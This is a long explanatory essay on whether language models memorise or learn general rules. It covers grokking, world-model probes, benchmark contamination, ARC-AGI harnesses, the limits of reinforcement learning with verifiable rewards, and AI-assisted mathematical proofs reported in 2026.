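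Like the designers of second-order optimisers, Merullo and colleagues had to approximate the curvature. They took the vectors a that enter a layer and the gradients g at its output, averaged the matrices aaᵀ and ggᵀ over about 20 million tokens, and found the eigenvectors of each average. Every pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, gives one component of the layer's weights, and the product of their eigenvalues is an estimate of that component's curvature. They then removed the flattest components from the feed-forward steps of three layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and kept enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60% of the total curvature.

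Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, which the team had not used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
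| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on the largest cities of countries. This fits the idea that each removed component is used for only a few examples.

The damage to mathematics is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. The model may have lost memorised sums, or arithmetic may depend on a precise mechanism that is seldom needed for ordinary text, and such a mechanism would also look flat on average. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, so a flat direction isn't necessarily a memory.

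The results give the cognitive core some support, since most logical reasoning survived without the components needed for recitation. But there is little sign that memory had been holding the reasoning back. Scores on logic stayed about the same, and in the paper's own example of improved logic, the edited model reached the right answer only after wrongly evaluating "False or not True" as true. The edit also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by about 0.18, roughly seven times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. (The test texts differ, so the comparison is rough.)

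Removing memories did improve an image classifier. The team had deliberately given 10% of its training images random labels, and the classifier had memorised most of them. After the edit, its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, and it gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%. The removed memories were false, and the classifier could learn the right labels from its many correctly labelled images. A language model can't learn a rare fact about a small company from the rest of its training data, so if it lost that memory, it would have to look the fact up.

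## Whether large models learn rules that carry over to new problems

Some patterns that a large model learns from its training text are exact rules, like the procedure for adding two numbers. Others are rough regularities that work in familiar cases and fail elsewhere. Both kinds lower the training loss, so researchers can't tell from a low loss which kind a model has learned. To find out, they have looked inside networks and given models problems unlike their training data.

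### Grokking

The clearest example of a network learning an exact rule comes from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the answer table for such operations and tested them on the rest. In one run, on division with 97 numbers instead of 12, the network got almost all its training examples right within a thousand steps but still failed on the test examples. After about a million steps, it got those right too. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking.

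Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums that are possible with 113 numbers. The network turns each number a into an angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the remaining steps. The attention and feed-forward layers add the two angles with the identities

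cos ω(a+b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

sin ω(a+b) = sin ωa · cos ωb + cos ωa · sin ωb

and the output layer gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos ω(a+b−c). The score is highest when c equals a + b. The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the starting point.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 1, for example, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

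Test accuracy jumps suddenly, but the network changes gradually. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts of the rotation algorithm form smoothly while memorised answers still hide their effect, and weight decay then removes the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* argues that weight decay favours the rule because memorising requires larger weights for every additional sum, while the rule requires weights of the same size however many sums it covers. With enough training data, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does. The theory correctly predicted that a network which had learned the rule would lose it after further training on a much smaller set of sums.

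Pretraining puts some of the same pressure on a large model, since it has far more text than the model can store. But the modular sums all follow one short rule without exceptions, and the network trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Language has many overlapping rules, and a rough version that covers 99% of cases may take less capacity than the exact one. Even on modular sums, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking became weaker as the task went from adding two numbers to adding five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that different training settings can also produce different internal mechanisms for the same sums.

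A production model handles addition less neatly. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The last-digit features also became active in very different texts that required the same addition, so the model is doing more than recalling a memorised answer, though it combines partial methods rather than using one general procedure.

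### Tests for world models

A world model is an internal model of how a situation works that can predict the results of an action. The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce one comes from the board game Othello. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They never showed it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. When they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the error rate on games with that opening was about 0.02%.

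To test whether the model represents the board internally, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong on under 2% of squares. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the activity until the probe classified a disc as the other colour. The model's predicted moves then changed to match the altered board.

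A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may encode the information in a form the probe wasn't trained to read. Simple linear probes did badly when researchers trained them to tell whether each disc was black or white, but worked when later researchers trained them to tell whether it belonged to the player about to move.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested behaviour instead, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models suggested was legal, but in a city where every junction allows all turns, even a model that did not track its position would score 100% on that test. So Vafa and colleagues also used pairs of routes that reach the same junction on the way to the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the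 same continuations after both. For routes that reach different junctions, they checked whether the model could distinguish which continuations were valid after each.

Models trained on efficient routes often failed both checks. The street map that the team reconstructed from one model's output had streets running in impossible directions and passing over others. When unexpected detours replaced just 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A transformer trained on random walks had a much more coherent map and handled detours far better, because random walks, unlike efficient routes, show what happens after a wrong turn. The failure therefore came largely from training data that a model could predict without a complete map, rather than from a fixed limit of the transformer or of next-token prediction.

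In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted positions in simulated solar systems very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had organised its knowledge around Newton's law. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

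Good orbit predictions don't require a force law. For a planet that moves in a circle and turns by an angle θ at each step, the position relative to the star obeys

next = 2 cos θ · current − previous

The test shows that learning to predict accurately on one task left the model poorly prepared for a closely related one, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to be general. It doesn't show that a transformer can't represent gravity, because a model can estimate θ from the last few positions and extend the orbit without representing mass or force.

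Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, compares such models to the astronomers who kept adding circles to their charts of the sky without finding the inverse-square law. He connects this to Gold's theorem, which shows that, for a rich enough class of possible rules, no method can guarantee that a learner who sees only valid examples will settle on the true rule. This fairly describes the case of the drivers who never make a wrong turn. But Krishnan thinks written reasoning and tools let a model overcome this limit by proposing a rule, testing it and correcting it.

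The Othello, Manhattan and orbit models were all small networks trained from scratch on one kind of data, so the strength of 2026 systems doesn't confirm or refute these failures. But the orbit study also tested three large models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, on a simpler version of the force task, and they didn't find Newton's law either.

### Tracing answers and changing questions

With a full-sized language model, one can ask which training documents an answer depends on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Retraining without each document would cost far too much, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss on the model's answer, d the gradient of the loss on a document, and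 H the matrix of the loss's curvature, the document's influence is roughly

gᵀ H⁻¹ d

A training document has a positive score for a question when a weight change that makes the document more probable would also make the answer more probable. Researchers used this score to rank 5 million training documents for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions.

For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only about 7% of the mathematics questions. A document that helped with one slope calculation also tended to help with others that used different numbers, and many of these documents explained the method or gave code for it. So on simple mathematics the models seem to draw on procedures rather than look up answers. The evidence is limited because the influence scores are approximations and the documents were a small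 sample of the training data.

A learned procedure may still be fragile. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, into templates for producing many versions with new names and numbers. Changing the names had little effect. Many small models did worse when the numbers changed, but GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and the altered problems.

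Adding irrelevant information lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and an added remark says that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Additions like this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 32 percentage points and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17.5. A model that had fully understood the quantities in the story shouldn't make this mistake. The models may have learned to use every number in the text because school problems nearly always require it.

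Changing the numbers in a problem therefore barely affected the best model of 2024. It would be very surprising if it still affected the models of 2026, which can prove new theorems. It is harder to rule out that irrelevant remarks still mislead them, because skill at difficult problems doesn't guarantee the ability to ignore a distraction. Finding out would require running the same test on current models.

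In another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones, and they wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt barely helped. This looked like evidence that they had never learned a general method.

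*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Alex Lawsen, 2025) identifies two flaws in the test. The solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks require 32,767, and writing them all out can exceed the model's output limit. Models that failed this way could write a short program that printed the right moves. Some of the larger versions of a second puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution.

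Even without an output limit, a solver that knows a rule can make a mistake in a long list of moves. One that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 8 disks in 77% of attempts and 10 disks in 36%, but almost never completes 15. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), restricted the river puzzle to solvable cases and found that models could handle more than a hundred pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. So the original conclusion was too strong, but the models did carry out the rule unreliably. Writing a program helps because a computer then executes the steps without mistakes.

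### Tasks built to be new

A changed version of a familiar problem still resembles something in the training data. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to avoid this resemblance. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as extending every line until it hits a wall, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Two people who took one hidden set of the original tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest. Every task in the harder ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public without training.

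Language models did badly on ARC for years. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the original tasks, ARC-AGI-1, in 2024. Two years later, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports. Smaller systems have also caught up. In the ARC Prize contest, where entries must run without internet access, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

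Much of the progress came from what ARC Prize (2025) calls refinement loops, in which a system proposes a rule, checks it against the example grids, and revises it if it doesn't fit. The examples give the system feedback on its rule, which the Manhattan and orbit models never got on their maps and laws.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces grids with small games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

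| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, rescored in April | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

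(The December scores come from Faisal's news report. The others trace back to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.)

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes a long history when space runs out, using the features each model's developer designed for managing long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 99.9% that circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from a different harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

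OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders wrote that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves too, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output.

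This changes how to interpret earlier accounts of the models' failures. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported on 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had both scored below 1%. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, coding agents had compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game. The errors were real, but a model that loses its conclusions after every move will make errors that have little to do with its ability to find rules.

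For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than extra thinking. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard score. At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so better handling of the history probably explains much of the difference. ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the fair comparison because it thinks a general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Together, the two scores show that Astra can work out the rules of nearly all these games but often loses track of them when it has to manage its own notes.

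On the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it wasn't succeeding by trying everything. It kept notes on objects, controls and plans in a compact shorthand that it made up during play. In another test, with access to a programming environment, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added code for combat and moving guards, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. That is an explicit world model, though Astra built it in text and code during the game instead of relying only on its weights.

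### Practice puzzles and leaked tests

The hidden games can't be in a model's training data unless someone leaks them. ARC Prize makes the stronger claim that they can't be memorised. But a company can study the public games, generate thousands of similar ones, and train on those. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's rise to 30%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* names targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

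There are signs of such training on the older tasks. Models receive the grids as digits, and only people see them in colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that some models' reasoning still used the right colour for each digit, although nobody had mentioned colours. They must have met ARC material before. The contest winners of 2025 also trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach 24%, which is very different from learning a new kind of task from a few examples.

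Practice can't account for all of the gains. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled with no change to its weights. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called DreamTeam that reached 38.1% on the public games in May 2026 by having several agents build and revise an executable model of each game. At that time the leading models alone were scoring under 1% on the official test. (Outsiders can tune a system to the public games, so its score on hidden ones might be lower.)

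Even if practice explains most of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, training on many different games might have taught the models either a general method for exploring an unfamiliar system or the typical tricks of ARC-style games. Scores on the hidden games can't show which, because the same designers made the hidden and public games in the same style. Finding out would require testing the models on games that differ more and more from the public ones, to see how quickly performance falls. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal says will require inventing new ideas.

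Contamination is easier to demonstrate on tests whose answers are public. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real faults in open-source software to fix and runs tests on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and stopped recommending the benchmark. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4%, or about 82, had tests that could reject a correct solution. These make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that scores well above 84% must have passed some of the faulty tests, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the published fix. Higher scores past that point may therefore be a sign of memorisation.

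The evidence from school mathematics is more reassuring. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote a new set of problems to match GSM8K. Some model families scored noticeably worse on the new problems, and models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops in score. The leading models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems, so leaked questions weren't the main reason for their high scores.

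### How reliable the rules are

A model's weights can hold an exact rule, as the modular addition network's do, but training on prediction only favours such a rule if the alternatives predict the training data worse. Otherwise, the model tends to learn something that works for the usual cases, like the Manhattan map. Adding examples of what happens after a mistake, like the random walks, makes the model learn the streets properly, but adding examples of one failure at a time may only move the errors elsewhere. We usually can't tell from a benchmark score which kind of data a developer has added.

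The 2026 systems can compensate for partial rules in their weights by writing down a candidate rule, testing it, and revising it. This works well in ARC-AGI-3, where every action has an immediate and predictable result. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Ordinary work often gives slower and vaguer feedback. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

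## What reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

Models learn much of their habit of testing and revising answers in the last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers disagree about whether this stage gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at using what it learned in pretraining. If the second view is right, later training can't easily teach a model what it didn't learn from next-token prediction.

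### Reinforcing what worked

In RLVR, the model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the standard form. An attempt y at a problem x earns a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the goal is to raise the average reward. The gradient of that average is

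average over attempts of r · ∇ log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y. For a correct attempt, this is the same gradient that pretraining would use if y were a page of training text. For a wrong one it is zero. The model is in effect imitating its own successes.

GRPO, a widely used version, also uses failed attempts by comparing them with other attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. The full method also rescales these weights and limits how far one step can move the probabilities. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so if the model spends a page on a mistaken approach and then reaches the right answer, training makes the mistaken approach more probable too. Karpathy stressed this flaw in his October 2025 interview.

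If all eight attempts fail, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 1%, about 8% of groups of eight contain a success. With a success rate of one in a million, only one group in 125,000 does. A network with random parameters and K2's vocabulary would write any particular 100-token answer about once in 10^540 attempts. RLVR therefore depends on pretraining to make successes common enough to learn from.

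Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a pretrained model. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek created R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The model's score on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

### At most one bit per attempt

A pass/fail mark carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took ten tokens or a million. It carries less if the result was nearly certain beforehand. For a success rate p, the average is

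H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at p = 0.01.

If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token from RLVR. In pretraining, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 2.84 bits per token, about 28,000 times as much. Most of those 2.84 bits are details that no model could predict, so this ratio overstates pretraining's advantage. By the refit scaling law, the reducible part of the loss is about 0.23 bits per token, which is still more than 2,000 times the maximum for RLVR.

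Several people published versions of this argument in 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the problem gets worse as developers train on longer tasks. Dwarkesh Patel added that a model gets the least information from problems it almost always fails. If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of adjustable weights should be able to hold it. John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which can supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training an add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole network.

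But these bits are more useful than most of the bits in pretraining. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token proof, learning the key idea lowered the total loss by only 0.13%. In RLVR the whole reward depends on whether the answer is right, so it can depend on the key idea, but not on an arbitrary surname or the author's style. A little information can also change behaviour a lot. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it takes only about 10 bits to pick it out, since 2^10 is 1,024. A general habit, such as checking whether a divisor could be zero, may take few bits to reinforce and then help with thousands of problems. So the argument shows that RLVR is an inefficient way to acquire facts, but it doesn't put a useful limit on how much better a model can get at solving problems.

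### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR creates abilities with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 256 attempts include at least one success 92% of the time. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@256 can solve the problems but does so unreliably.

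A base model might solve each of ten test problems in 5% of attempts, so its pass@1 would be 5% and its pass@256 almost 100%. If, after RLVR, it solved eight of them half the time and never solved the other two, its pass@1 would rise to 40% but its pass@256 would fall to 80%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

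Lucky guesses might explain some of the base models' success, since a wrong derivation can end in the right number. To check this, the team read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved in one set of school mathematics. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and 24 had at least one sound solution. The team also examined two problems and found that the base model already gave high probability to the RLVR-trained model's solutions.

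A third model was trained to imitate the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It beat the base model at every k, so a network of this size could learn to reason better than RLVR had trained it to. RLVR was also poor at sharpening. Yue and colleagues tried six versions of the algorithm, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Even if the base model did set the limit, current methods would be far from reaching it.

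Those experiments used fairly small models and short training runs, and the team left open whether longer training would change the result. NVIDIA researchers reported in 2025 that it did. In their ProRL project, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles, with measures to keep its answers varied. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest, and on some puzzles the trained model succeeded consistently where the starting model had failed at every attempt. On some mathematics tests, however, pass@k at high k fell, as it had in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

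A model can learn an ability it almost never shows at the start if it first trains on easier problems that lead up to it. Suppose practice on three-step puzzles raises the success rate on six-step puzzles from one in a million to one in a hundred. The model then solves six-step puzzles often enough for training to reinforce its successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that standard RLVR gets no signal from the problems that most need new ways of reasoning, and claims that a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

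The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. No finite number of failures shows that a base model's success rate is zero, and Yue and colleagues note that random typing would eventually produce any solution. If RLVR raises a success rate from one in a billion to one in two, we could call that sharpening, but the ability is new for any practical purpose, because nobody can run a billion attempts at every problem, and outside mathematics and programming there is often no program that can identify the successful attempt.

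### Returns to more reinforcement learning

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a team led by researchers at Meta used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with RL compute. Performance followed an S-shaped curve. The share of the possible gain that a run achieves is

1 / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the run has achieved half of the gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, ten times M gives 91% of the gain and a hundred times M gives 99%.

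Most changes to the method affected how quickly the curve rose, while a few raised the ceiling. A larger base model also had a higher ceiling. This fits the view that pretraining limits what RLVR can do, but the ceiling applies to problems like those used in training. Developers can move to harder problems once a model has mastered these, and the curve for one set of problems doesn't predict where that process ends.

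### Is human knowledge a ceiling?

If RLVR only sharpens what a model learned from human text, it might not take the model beyond what people already know. In Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, an early 2026 interview, Steven Byrnes made the milder claim that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done or written about. Mathematics is a good test of this because a proof can be both new and checkable.

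Benchmark scores can't settle whether models are limited to human ability. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, and Epoch AI declared it saturated. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a model could get a perfect score without exceeding human ability.

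Open problems are a better test, provided they really are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions that the owner of a website listing the problems had missed.

The Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger case. It is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof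 was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

No training text contained this proof, so models can help produce knowledge that people didn't have. Alpöge and Claude produced it together over about six weeks. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*), and Claude then supplied key steps. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)) and admits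 that he doesn't yet understand the whole argument.

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, released on 6 October 2026, cover far more problems but have been checked much less. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. A fixed-budget run on Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems reportedly solved two. Current systems can therefore solve some open problems but fail on most of those they attempt.

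OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and the company revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland told Scientific American that such claims should count as unverified until outsiders can run the model (reported in Engadget, *OpenAI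 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in the code, so somebody still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof and the accompanying paper didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

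The state of OpenAI's other large claims varies:

| Claim | Outside checking by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A special case of the Hodge conjecture, in geometry | None completed |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how slow certain computations must be | No verdict found from the experts who agreed to examine it |
| Existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code matches the claim, but critics dispute its importance |

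The first row comes from 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The second comes from *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) and Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Enter.co article adds that the examiners include two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, and that they don't want their involvement taken as certification. The physicists who checked the Yang–Mills code said they didn't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes the kind of existence proof OpenAI produced.

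A weaker form of the ceiling is still possible, because the 2026 results are better evidence that models can extend existing theories than that they can invent new ones. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, said in Mint's report on the proof that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. He guesses that the second half of the problem, where no such groundwork exists, is still "pretty far off". Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so the difference between models and people is less sharp than it may appear.

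### A thin layer over imitation?

Byrnes thinks that even the models of 2026 get most of their ability from imitation, by which he means both pretraining and later training on demonstrations, and that RLVR adds only a little. He argues that RLVR provides so little information that it changes the weights much less than pretraining does, even when developers spend similar amounts of compute on the two.

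Byrnes also compares how much each stage changes the model. He cites a finding that if an RLVR-trained model gets the right answer on its first attempt, the base model can usually get it within a thousand attempts. By this measure, RLVR contributes about 10 bits. Pretraining contributes hundreds or thousands of bits, since a network with random weights would almost never produce the right answer. Byrnes adds that some researchers have matched RLVR's results without reinforcement learning, by sampling from a base model more cleverly. He doesn't fully trust this evidence, because researchers outside the leading companies may not know the best methods.

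The 10-bit figure comes from fairly short problems, and the contribution can grow with the length of the task. Suppose a base model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, and RLVR raises this to 99.9%. On a task with 100 steps, where every step must be right, the base model succeeds once in about 38,000 attempts and the trained model 90% of the time. That is a difference of about 15 bits. On a task with 300 steps, the base model succeeds once in about 50 trillion attempts and the trained model 74% of the time, a difference of more than 45 bits. The improvement in each step is modest, but only the trained model can do the job. (Real tasks are more forgiving, since a model can often notice a mistake and go back.)

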